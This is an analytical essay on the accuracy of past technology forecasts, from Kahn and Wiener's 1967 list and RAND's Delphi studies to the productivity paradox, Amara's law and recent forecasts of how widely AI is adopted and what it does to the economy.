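Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Wiener published their list of a hundred innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967) and called them "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list ranged from lasers to human hibernation.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. One meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, two a good prediction that had come true, three "not yet", four wrong, and five, roughly, "what were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of two or better, which counted as accurate.

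The judges gave the best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave the worst ratings to human hibernation for short or long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

Richard Albright's pass mark gives odd results in close cases. A forecast fails if seven judges give it a two and the eighth says "not yet", because the average is 2.125. But it passes if four judges call it remarkable and the other four say it hasn't happened, because the average is exactly two. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the forecasts had come true.

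Even so, a second scorer got much the same total. Andy Hines, who runs a programme in forecasting at the University of Houston, doubted the low figure and marked the list strictly himself. He judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. He had earlier put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 per cent, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his own predictions. Both of these higher scores came from people marking their own forecasts, but the lists contain different forecasts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

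The share of the hundred forecasts counted as correct ranges from 45 to 74 per cent, depending mainly on whether near misses are included.

Albright split the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field scored above about 50 per cent. He thinks computers and communication did better because their power was rising and their cost falling steadily, and forecasters in 1967 could already see both trends.

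The 80 per cent needs some discounting, though. "Pervasive business use of computers" was a safe forecast when tens of thousands of American computers were already at work. More importantly, anything that happened by 2000 counted as a success, even though Kahn and Wiener thought most of the innovations would arrive "long before" then. Of the ten items that RAND's panel expected by 1990, six would have passed with a deadline of 2000, but only one passed by its own date.

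### Ninety per cent sure, forty-five per cent right

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that for each of the hundred innovations they listed, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would come true, they predicted about twice as many as did.

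The sentence could also mean only that Kahn and Wiener agreed that 90 to 95 of the innovations had "a great likelihood" of happening. If that meant a 65 per cent chance for each, they should have expected about sixty successes.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the next list in the book contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If the 25 were less likely than the first hundred, each of the hundred must have had a chance of more than 83 per cent. At least 83 should then have come true, but about 45 did.

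This argument seems right, though it relies heavily on one loose phrase about betting odds. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely". Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

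Applying his argument to Albright's fields makes the computing forecasts look better. The 80 per cent success rate in computers and communication is only slightly below 83 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener were about as accurate there as they thought they were. Almost all of their overconfidence came from the other eight fields.

### The automatic factory

In 1971 CIRP, an international association of production engineers, published a Delphi forecast about manufacturing. M. Eugene Merchant, of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, summarised it at a computing conference in 1975. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces the main passage of his summary. The panel reached good agreement on 94 events, 24 of which pointed to a fully automatic, computer-run factory well before 2000.

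Merchant picked out three:

- by 1980, software that automates and optimises every step in making a part would be in wide use;
- by 1985, complete plants would run automatically under a central computer;
- by 1990, more than half of the machine tools produced would belong to systems that a central computer controls, with automatic handling of parts between them.

The forecast for 1985 has come closest. Since about 2001 the Japanese company Fanuc has run a factory in which robots build other robots, unattended for up to a month at a time. If one such plant is enough to fulfill the forecast, the timing error is 16 years and the stretch ratio is 2.1. The other two forecasts have not come true as of 2026. Programs now plan much of the cutting of a metal part, but people still choose the tools and fixtures for most jobs, and workshops still buy most machine tools as stand-alone units. The stretch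 ratios are at least 6.1 for the software forecast and at least 2.9 for the machine tool forecast.

Michel Baudin mainly criticizes the panel for expecting one central computer to do everything, when minicomputers and small dedicated controllers were already taking over factory control in 1975. Believers in the computer utility made the same mistake about the home. Baudin also notes that Merchant seems to treat metalworking as the whole of manufacturing.

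Production engineers presumably knew more about factories than RAND's panel did, but the dates they forecast were no more accurate. Working on automation may even have made their forecasts worse, since they saw the most advanced plants and the most enthusiastic customers.

The contributors to the 1969 Delphi study in *Should we trust the oracle?* were disillusioned and gave their own forecasts a poor rating. That rating also deserves some weight, because people usually judge their own forecasts generously, as Hines's figures suggest.

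### Sackman's attack

By then RAND had published a severe criticism of Delphi, its own invention. In *Delphi Assessment*, Harold Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against American psychologists' professional standards for tests and questionnaires. He concluded that governments and companies should stop using Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman mainly criticized how the panels reached consensus. Helmer had argued that anonymous rounds protect experts from loud or eminent colleagues. Sackman replied that telling people the group's median is also a form of pressure, because it amounts to telling them the correct answer. He compared the later rounds to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a point of light that appeared to move. They disagreed at first about how far it moved, but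 once they heard each other's estimates, they settled on a common figure within three or four sessions, even though the light never moved.

The comparison is a little unfair, because panellists can exchange real information as well as numbers. But Sackman cites an experiment by RAND's Norman Dalkey in which showing panellists only the median produced as much agreement as showing them the median with reasons. RAND's IQ item also fits Sackman's account, since the panel agreed more but was less accurate after its final round.

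Sackman also thought panellists answered too quickly. While writing his report, he took part in a Delphi study for Bell Canada on future communication services at home. The organisers told participants that its 207 questions should take no more than an hour, and he took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds a question. To illustrate the quality of such answers, he cited Baran's work on home services, in which experts' first-round estimates of the average value of one kind of electronic payment ranged from one cent to a hundred dollars. Sackman suspected that most organisers published only the narrower range from later rounds.

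Delphi's users rarely compared their forecasts with what happened, or with a simple rule. To illustrate a comparison with a simple rule, Sackman cited the economist Victor Zarnowitz's study of eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output between 1953 and 1963. The experts missed by $10 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for the assumption that output would rise by as much as in the previous year. Sackman treats the two errors as effectively the same, although the experts did slightly better.

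Sackman's case has gaps. He admitted that he had not surveyed every application of Delphi, and that he had suggested but not proved that most of its results were unreliable. His standards also come from psychological testing, where an examiner can try out a questionnaire on hundreds of people and check the answers within a few years. Better sampling and clearer wording would have helped RAND's panel, but its members still would not have known when someone would build a good machine translator.

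### The defence

Several defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Joseph Coates, who worked on technology assessment for the US government, called Delphi a method of last resort for problems too complex for any adequate model. He thought its value lay in making people aware of the issues rather than in the figures the panels agreed on. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were bad but said Sackman had confused poor uses of the method with the method itself.

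Coates's defence may be right, but accepting it means giving up most of what organisers were selling. Few companies would have paid for a list of median years if the years had not mattered. Gordon and Helmer had taken a middle position in 1964. They did not claim that their predictions were reliable, but argued that planners would rely on someone's guesses anyway, and that the usual ways of collecting guesses had the same faults, only worse.

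They had also dealt with the objection that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after people read a forecast of *x*. The forecaster needs a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, and one exists as long as *f* has no sudden jumps. Suppose a warning makes people act, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. A forecast of 0.8 would lower the probability to 0.32, but a forecast of 0.5 would make it 0.5, matching the forecast. This result doesn't help much in practice, because nobody knows *f*.

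The experimental evidence for Delphi was thin. Helmer reported a trial from late 1965 in which twenty members of a business school in Los Angeles forecast ten economic indicators for two periods. For each indicator, he took the median forecast of those who rated themselves most competent. It was more accurate than the whole group's median in about two-thirds of the twenty cases, a result that chance alone would produce roughly one time in ten. The result also fits poorly with IBM's later study, in which the self-declared experts gave much the same dates as everyone else.

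Supporters of the Delphi method often cited a 1966 dissertation in which anonymous panels forecast short-term economic figures better than groups that met in person. Sackman objected that the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to follow a timetable designed for Delphi. In another experiment, groups that met in person were better than Delphi panels at estimating the work needed to write software.

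Delphi remained in wide use after the attack, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), which credits it with having "improved the value of an entire generation of forecasts." The report's source for this is Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), a handbook with a foreword by Helmer, so the praise comes from supporters of the method.

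Nobody seems to have put RAND's questions to individual experts in 1964 and compared their dates with the panel's, which would have been the most useful test. The nearest substitute is to compare the panel with people who forecast without one. Greenberger's stretch ratio for online services at home was 1.4, Turing's for his five-minute game was 1.5, and Simon and Newell's for the chess champion was 4.0. RAND's median ratio, between 2.3 and 2.6, is within this range. The questions differed in difficulty, but there is no sign that four rounds of questionnaires gave better dates than one well-informed person could have given.

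## Why were some kinds of forecast right and others wrong?

RAND's panel did no better than individual forecasters, so a forecast's success probably depended more on its subject than on the procedure used to make it. Forecasts of prices and components mostly came true on time, while those that depended on many people changing their behavior mostly came true late. Five explanations account for much of this pattern. The most obvious, falling costs, explains less than it seems to.

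### Costs that kept falling

Albright thought Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did well because computers were already getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967. He suggested that these trends lasted because cheaper components make experiments cheaper, so more people can try out ideas, some of which make the components cheaper again. Nuclear excavation, one of the worst-rated forecasts on the list, had no such feedback because hardly anyone could try it.

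The price forecasts by Moore for chips, Bell for complete machines and McCarthy for terminals all extended a trend, and all were largely accurate.

But other trends looked just as steady at the time. The cruising speed of airliners rose from about 200 miles an hour for the DC-3 in 1936 to almost 600 for the Boeing 707 in 1958. Had it tripled again by 1980, it would have reached about 1,800. Concorde flew at 1,350 but retired in 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than the 707. The economist John Kay argues that someone who projected the historic pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics.

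Albright's explanation is therefore partly circular. Extrapolation worked in the field where the trend continued, and it is hard to tell in advance which field that will be. His loop is a reasonable test, but he described it after he knew which forecasts had been right.

A trend in cost can also show when a machine will become affordable, but not whether people will want it, and it is a poor guide to how they will use it. Kurzweil, who relies heavily on continuing exponential trends, judged 78 per cent of his own predictions entirely correct and another 8 per cent essentially correct. Luu's *Futurist predictions* put their accuracy at 7 per cent. The gap must come partly from different marking rules.

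### The electric motor and the computer

Prices also leave out everything a buyer has to change to use a machine. The best-known statement of the problem is in a book review by Solow (1987), *We'd better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 1.1 per cent a year afterwards.

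In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied that the same thing had happened with electricity. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he dated the first central power stations to 1881. By his figures, electric motors supplied less than 0.5 per cent of the power in American factories at the end of that decade, about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. He put the halfway point in the 1920s. Figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* work out at 55 per cent for 1919 and 82 per cent for 1929, so the halfway point came slightly earlier, but this barely affects his argument. In *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, David and Wright found that factory output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year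 from 1919 to 1929.

The delay came from how factories were built and how work was organized. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which added equipment without changing how anyone worked. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

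David also used algebra to argue that the gains should come late. Suppose a new method needs a fraction *g* less input for the same output, and a share *s* of production uses it. Average input per unit is 1 − *gs*, so productivity is 1/(1 − *gs*). If adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the growth in productivity is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *gs*). For a method that halves the input needed (*g* = 0.5), growth peaks when 59 per cent of production has switched. At 5 per cent adoption, growth is only a seventh of the peak. By David's figures, computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services of all business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. So when Solow wrote, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in the early 1900s.

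Triplett doubted the comparison between computers and electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity had not fallen in a similar way. He argued that the two technologies therefore spread in opposite orders. Electricity first let firms do new things, such as build factories away from rivers, while the old water mills kept running because water was cheaper. Computers first replaced existing calculators and card sorters, and the new uses came later. He also reviewed a simpler answer to Solow, which was that computers made up only about 2 per cent of the capital stock and so could not have added much to growth, whatever firms did with them.

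David replied that electricity prices fell by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920, while the price of computing services, including software, fell by only about 8 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. He thought the pace depended mainly on how hard it was to change everything around the machine. He also warned against using the dynamo to predict the computer's future path.

Triplett seems right that the comparison is a poor guide to timing, but his main fact also supports David's account. If hardware became two thousand times cheaper and offices still took decades to reorganise, the price of hardware was not what held them back. American output per hour did grow faster from about 1995, as David had hoped, but its growth slowed again after about ten years, which his account explains less well than the delay.

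David's idea fits the RAND forecasts fairly well. Computer tracking of aircraft came within a year of the forecast date, and a single federal agency could buy the machines and train the controllers. Direct links between stores and banks came about 16 years late, and they needed thousands of firms to agree on a system. The idea does not explain the automatic translator, which was late because nobody knew how to build one.

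Old technologies can also improve, or benefit from the new one. Odlyzko (2010), in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, notes that both supporters and opponents of railways expected them to replace the horse, but the number of horses in Britain grew until 1905 because people needed them to get goods to the railway. Similarly, the use of checks and office paper grew when computers made checks cheaper to sort and paper cheaper to print on. Odlyzko adds that people have predicted for about two centuries that better communications would reduce travel, but that the two have always grown together.

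### The same machine, only cheaper

The idea of the computer utility and RCA's forecast of 220,000 computers both rested on the assumption that a computer would remain a large machine belonging to an organisation. Better data were available.

Forecasters knew that computing costs were falling quickly, but they applied the trend to the cost of an hour on a central machine rather than the cost of owning a small one. DEC's PDP-8 minicomputer cost $18,000 in 1965. Bell and Gray estimated that the price of complete systems fell about 20 per cent a year, which would bring a machine like it down to about $1,240 by 1977. In June of that year the Apple II, a ready-made personal computer with a little less memory, went on sale for $1,298. Their estimate was made in hindsight, but Licklider and Taylor wrote in 1968 that processing costs were halving every two years. At that rate, the PDP-8 would have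 reached the Apple's price around 1973, so someone in 1968 could have dated the home computer to within about five years.

It may be unfair to expect more of the forecasters, because the personal computer had an unusual origin. According to David, the microprocessor began as an attempt to make a more flexible chip for pocket calculators, but it lost that market to cheaper specialised chips.

The explanation also has exceptions. Bush made nearly the opposite mistake, since he expected a different device for each job. And the old arrangement lasted longer in offices than at home. David describes how companies around 1990 often used their personal computers as terminals for a mainframe, using only a small fraction of their power. A forecaster who expected office workers to sit at terminals connected to a central machine would have been right about many of them, though he would have been surprised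 by the computing power on their desks.

### Uses that were not worth the price

Early computer users often copied their old ways of working. Triplett gives the example of the first computer programs for statistical regression, which reused shortcuts designed for mechanical calculators. These shortcuts caused errors in the first or second significant digit of the results, although the computer was fast enough to do the sums properly.

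Forecasters had similar difficulty with new uses, partly because computing was expensive. Triplett recalled that as a graduate student he took his punched cards to the computer centre and waited, because computer time was worth more than his. By 1998 the computer on his desk sat idle until he needed it. People computerise the most valuable tasks first, so each fall in price brings in tasks that are worth less. At the $16 an hour that Licklider and Taylor estimated in 1968, nobody would have suggested using a computer to settle an argument about an actor's name. Such uses would have looked silly on a list of important applications, but together they now take up much of the time people spend on computers.

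Some uses were hard to imagine until people tried them. *Predicting the future*, a paper from MIT, quotes a report by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse. Engelbart had let several people work together through their computers, and he called the improvement in the group's work a bonus that "wasn't easily foreseen".

This explanation is weaker for services in the home. Most of Baran's thirty services were existing tasks done through a screen, and nearly all thirty were available by 2000. The explanation also accounts better for the uses that forecasters missed than for the forecasts they got wrong, since a panel that listed only familiar tasks could be mostly right and still miss the spreadsheet.

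Even when experts chose a familiar task, they could misjudge what mattered to the people doing it. Elton describes how technical experts in the late 1970s expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine easily, because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. Businesses took up fax first, probably because it was easier to learn and had fewer competing standards. Similarly, backers of video conferencing assumed that people in a meeting needed to see each other, but in 1989 Americans spent $380 million on audio conferencing and only $203 million on two-way video conferencing.

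### Method, horizon and home video

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast, including its subject, method and time horizon, affected its accuracy. Only the method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were most accurate about whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were most accurate about when.

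The result about experts closely fits the record of the 1960s, when Greenberger, Baran and the RAND panel were much better at predicting what would happen than when.

The result about method is harder to interpret, because a trend line needs a series of past prices, populations or speeds, and those quantities may be easier to forecast by any method. No such series existed for machines that write music or for shopping from home. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not show why. A larger follow-up in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which ones would be accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

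Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, studied only forecasts for ten or more years ahead, on subjects from energy to population. Her 435 verified forecasts came from 16 documents, including RAND's 1964 study and *The Year 2000*. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years ahead. Together with the result of Fye and colleagues, this suggests that accuracy falls during the first ten years or so and then levels off.

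Her rule for success partly explains the levelling off. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast can be off by three years and a thirty-year one by nine. Even by this generous rule, only three of the eleven RAND forecasts about computing and automatic control succeed: aircraft tracking, legal search and automated rapid transit.

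Home video is a useful comparison because it had falling costs, famous manufacturers and plenty of forecasts. *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services* (Klopfenstein, 1989) collected forecasts for videodisc players and videocassette recorders from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and separated their correct assumptions from their incorrect ones. Both machines did the same basic job, but their sales were very different. RCA, the company behind the forecast of 220,000 computers, launched a videodisc player in 1981 and gave up in 1984 after losing more than half a billion dollars. By 1990 about two-thirds of American households had a videocassette recorder. RCA's player could only play discs that people bought or rented, while a recorder could also tape television programmes. A forecaster who expected people to watch films at home whenever they liked was right,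 but that was little help in choosing which machine to make.

Elton suggests that the need to win funding, which has little to do with forecasting method, causes some errors. A manager who wants money for a new service will not tell the board that the service has a 40 per cent chance of success. Elton therefore expected most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict success. This explanation fits videotex well. It does not fit IBM's forecast of 50 sales for the 650, but IBM's planners already had a profitable punched-card business and less reason to exaggerate.

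### Does Amara's law hold?

Amara's law is that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, for which Baran had surveyed the home market. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says its date and context are unclear and that colleagues remember Amara making the point in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating by 1965, when Licklider, whom Futility Closet also quotes, wrote of a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

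Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the bias to excited people overlooking both the mundane obstacles to a new technology and the way its effects compound. To illustrate the second cause, suppose a forecaster expects another 2 per cent of households to adopt a device every year, while the true share starts at 1 per cent and doubles every four years. After 12 years the forecast is 24 per cent and the true share is 8 per cent. After 24 years the forecast is 48 per cent and the true share is 64 per cent. But if the share doubles only every eight years, the forecast stays ahead of it until the forecast reaches 100 per cent. So in this simple case, the saying is true only of technologies that spread quickly.

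The forecasts of the period give a similarly mixed result.

| Subject | Forecasts for the next few years | Forecasts for decades ahead | Does the saying fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services at home | Too high | Late, but use eventually became nearly universal | Mostly |
| Number of computers | Too low (IBM's 650) | Far too low (RCA) | Long run only |
| Chips | About right (Moore) | Too low (Bell's expected levelling off) | Long run only |
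| Chess and translation | Too high (Simon and Newell, Dostert) | Too low (Dreyfus) | Yes, but the errors came from opposite camps |
| Productivity and incomes | Too high | Too high | Short run only |
| Innovations outside computing | Not scored | Too high (Kahn and Wiener) | No |

Amara's saying fits communication services best and innovations outside computing worst. Odlyzko's list of technologies that surprised people by their success (railways, cars, computers and mobile phones) supports the claim that people underestimate technology in the long run. His evidence for computers, Olsen's remark about the home, is weaker than his evidence for mobile phones. The forecast usually quoted for mobile phones, from the early 1980s, was 900,000 American subscribers by 2000, and the true number was over 100 million. But Odlyzko chose technologies that succeeded, and people don't apply the saying to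 ones that failed, such as human hibernation.

The two large studies, by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins, also count against the short-run half of the claim, because both found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. This result probably understates how over-optimistic forecasters were, though, because Mullins could measure a timing error only for events that had happened.

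Nobody can falsify the saying in its usual form, because it does not define the short run or the long run. If a technology disappoints for forty years, a believer can answer that the long run hasn't started. Ridley gives a version with numbers in *How Innovation Works*, quoted by Zender. He says people expect too much of an innovation over ten years and too little over twenty, but get it about right at fifteen. The RAND panel's forecasts provide a rough test of this. Nine of its forecasts about computing and automatic control looked ten to fifteen years ahead, and six of those were at least fourteen years too early. Turing's fifty-year forecast was also too early, by 25 years.

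Licklider's version, that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, is the easiest to test. If it were right, his own 1968 forecast that computer networks might reach "critical size" in six years should have been too cautious. Instead, it took about 22 years, if critical size means that most American university scientists could reach one another online.

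## What is being forecast about the spread of AI, and how have such forecasts done so far?

Licklider and Taylor's experimental network was running about when they expected, but most university scientists could not use such a network until around 1990. Forecasts about artificial intelligence face a similar gap between what is technically possible and what is widely used. A capability forecast is about what the best system can do, such as solving a contest problem or repairing a program. A diffusion forecast is about how many people and firms use AI, which tasks they use it for, and how that use affects output and jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that predictions about AI and the economy unavoidably combine the two.

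Since 2019, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Some of their forecasts of its spread were too high and others too low, and hardly any of those made more than a year ahead have reached their target dates.

### Fast research or slow offices

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027, according to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, the company's best system is making a year's worth of breakthroughs every week. The group later explained that 2027 was its single most likely year but that its medians were somewhat later, so it gave the main event less than an even chance of happening by the end of 2027. The newsletter also mentions a tracker that rates 91 per cent of the predictions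 assessed so far as accurate. Only 18 per cent had been assessed, presumably the early ones, which looked least far ahead.

In the same month the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to keep improving but thought its economic effects would take decades, because firms, professions and regulators change slowly. They cited David's history of the electric motor as part of their evidence.

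The two sides disagree more about how much AI adoption in ordinary offices matters than about how quickly it will happen. In *AI 2027*, rapid progress requires only one company to use AI well in its own research, so slow adoption elsewhere causes little delay. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system can learn to do important work without slow trials in the real world. Their forecast is also harder to score, because a prediction of "decades" can hardly be proved wrong before the 2030s.

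### Numbers for 2030

Forecasts that give numbers and dates come mainly from surveys and economic models. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one such survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members as leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, reports some of the panel's forecasts.

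Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, among other groups, between October 2025 and February 2026, according to beSpacific's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms. The estimate in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) comes from an economic model. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, such as ChatGPT. The most alarming forecast came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

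| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Generative AI assists 18% of US work hours | 2025 | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | Driverless cars make 20% of US ride-hailing trips | 2025 | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | White-collar employment rises 2% | 2025 | 2030 |
| Amodei | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | 2025 | 2030 |
| Economists | US output grows 2.5% a year | 2025–26 | 2030 |
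| Executives | Productivity up 1.4% and jobs down 0.7% at their own firms | About 2026 | About 2029 |
| Penn Wharton | AI makes US output 1.5% higher | 2025 | 2035 |

LEAP's experts and Amodei can't both be right about jobs unless almost all the losses fall outside white-collar work, and most people expect the opposite from AI. But Amodei's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said "could", just as Greenberger said "may".

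The forecast for driverless cars requires the fastest growth. Wladawsky-Berger puts the starting share at 0.27 per cent. If that figure is from the end of 2024, the share must roughly double every year for six years. The Canadian reviewers of 1979 found that few inventions had grown so fast for so long.

The economists' figure of 2.5 per cent is only half a point above the usual official forecast for the next few years. Karger and colleagues also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. The economists still expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050, with 55 per cent of adults in the labour force, compared with 62 per cent now. That growth rate would resemble those of the decades after the Second World War. Economists who gave this answer seem to assume either that firms would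 take a very long time to use such machines, or that the work machines still could not do would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about how soon it would arrive. More accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore settle few of their arguments. Estimates of the economic effects also vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite one by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of 0.4 to 1.3 points. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

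### How many people and firms use AI now

The most careful count of AI use by American businesses is a Census Bureau survey that goes out every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. A forecast made in early 2025 that 18 per cent of firms would use AI by December would have been right under the new question and about 8 points too high under the old one.

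The two most recent Census figures in the table come from the consultancy Kent Applied's page on the survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Other surveys put different questions to different groups of people. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two commercial sources, the consulting firm McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. Tom's Hardware reports Gallup's poll of employees in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The figures for individual workers come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, as reported in the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

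| What counts as use | Who | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in any business function, past two weeks | US businesses | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 |
| Same | US businesses with 250 or more staff | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to Oct 2026 |
| A payment for an AI product that month | US businesses that use Ramp | 55.9% | Sept 2026 |
| Regular use in at least one function | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |
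| Any use at work | US employees | 50% | Feb 2026 |
| Generative AI for work in the past week | Employed US adults under 65 | 39.2% | Spring 2026 |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | Same | 6.3% | Spring 2026 |
| Work hours that it saves | Same | 2.2% | Spring 2026 |

All these figures can be true at once, because a firm of a thousand people can count as a user if one employee uses AI. Nearly nine in ten organisations in McKinsey's survey use AI, while it assists about one American work hour in sixteen. People also quote the figures carelessly. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" use AI, but its data cover only Ramp's customers, and the Census figure for the same month is less than half as high.

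*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. In two of them, about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI and about 41 per cent of workers used it. In the third, a survey of executives reported by the trade publication TechInformed, 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The Fed attributes the gaps partly to differences in what people know, since a manager may be unaware of what the staff do, and partly to a wish to look up to date.

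Generative AI is now widespread among American adults but not among American businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of adults under 65 used it in May 2026, up from 45 per cent in August 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That comparison slightly favours AI, because people could use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already had.

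### Which tasks people use it for

Bick, Blandin and Deming also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they used AI for, and called the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were ones for which more than half of the people doing them used AI. The leading uses were reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, and 61 per cent of the people who do each task used AI for it. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect samples from patients.

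These answers can also be used to check earlier forecasts by economists, who rated each occupation's "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or help with. Some of these ratings explain about half of the variation in use between occupations, which is respectable for forecasts from job descriptions. But they were far off for some occupations. The ratings implied that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, and 17 per cent do, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share.

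The ratings poorly predict which individuals will use AI. Bick and his colleagues found that people who had used it for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks than newer users did. They think learning takes effort, and that use will deepen as more people make that effort. This is plausible, but keen users may simply have started earlier.

### Machines improved faster than forecast

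Forecasters have a longer record on AI's capabilities than on its spread. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and possibly in economic indicators. Those indicators were measures such as the market value of technology companies, so they are a poor measure of how many people used AI.

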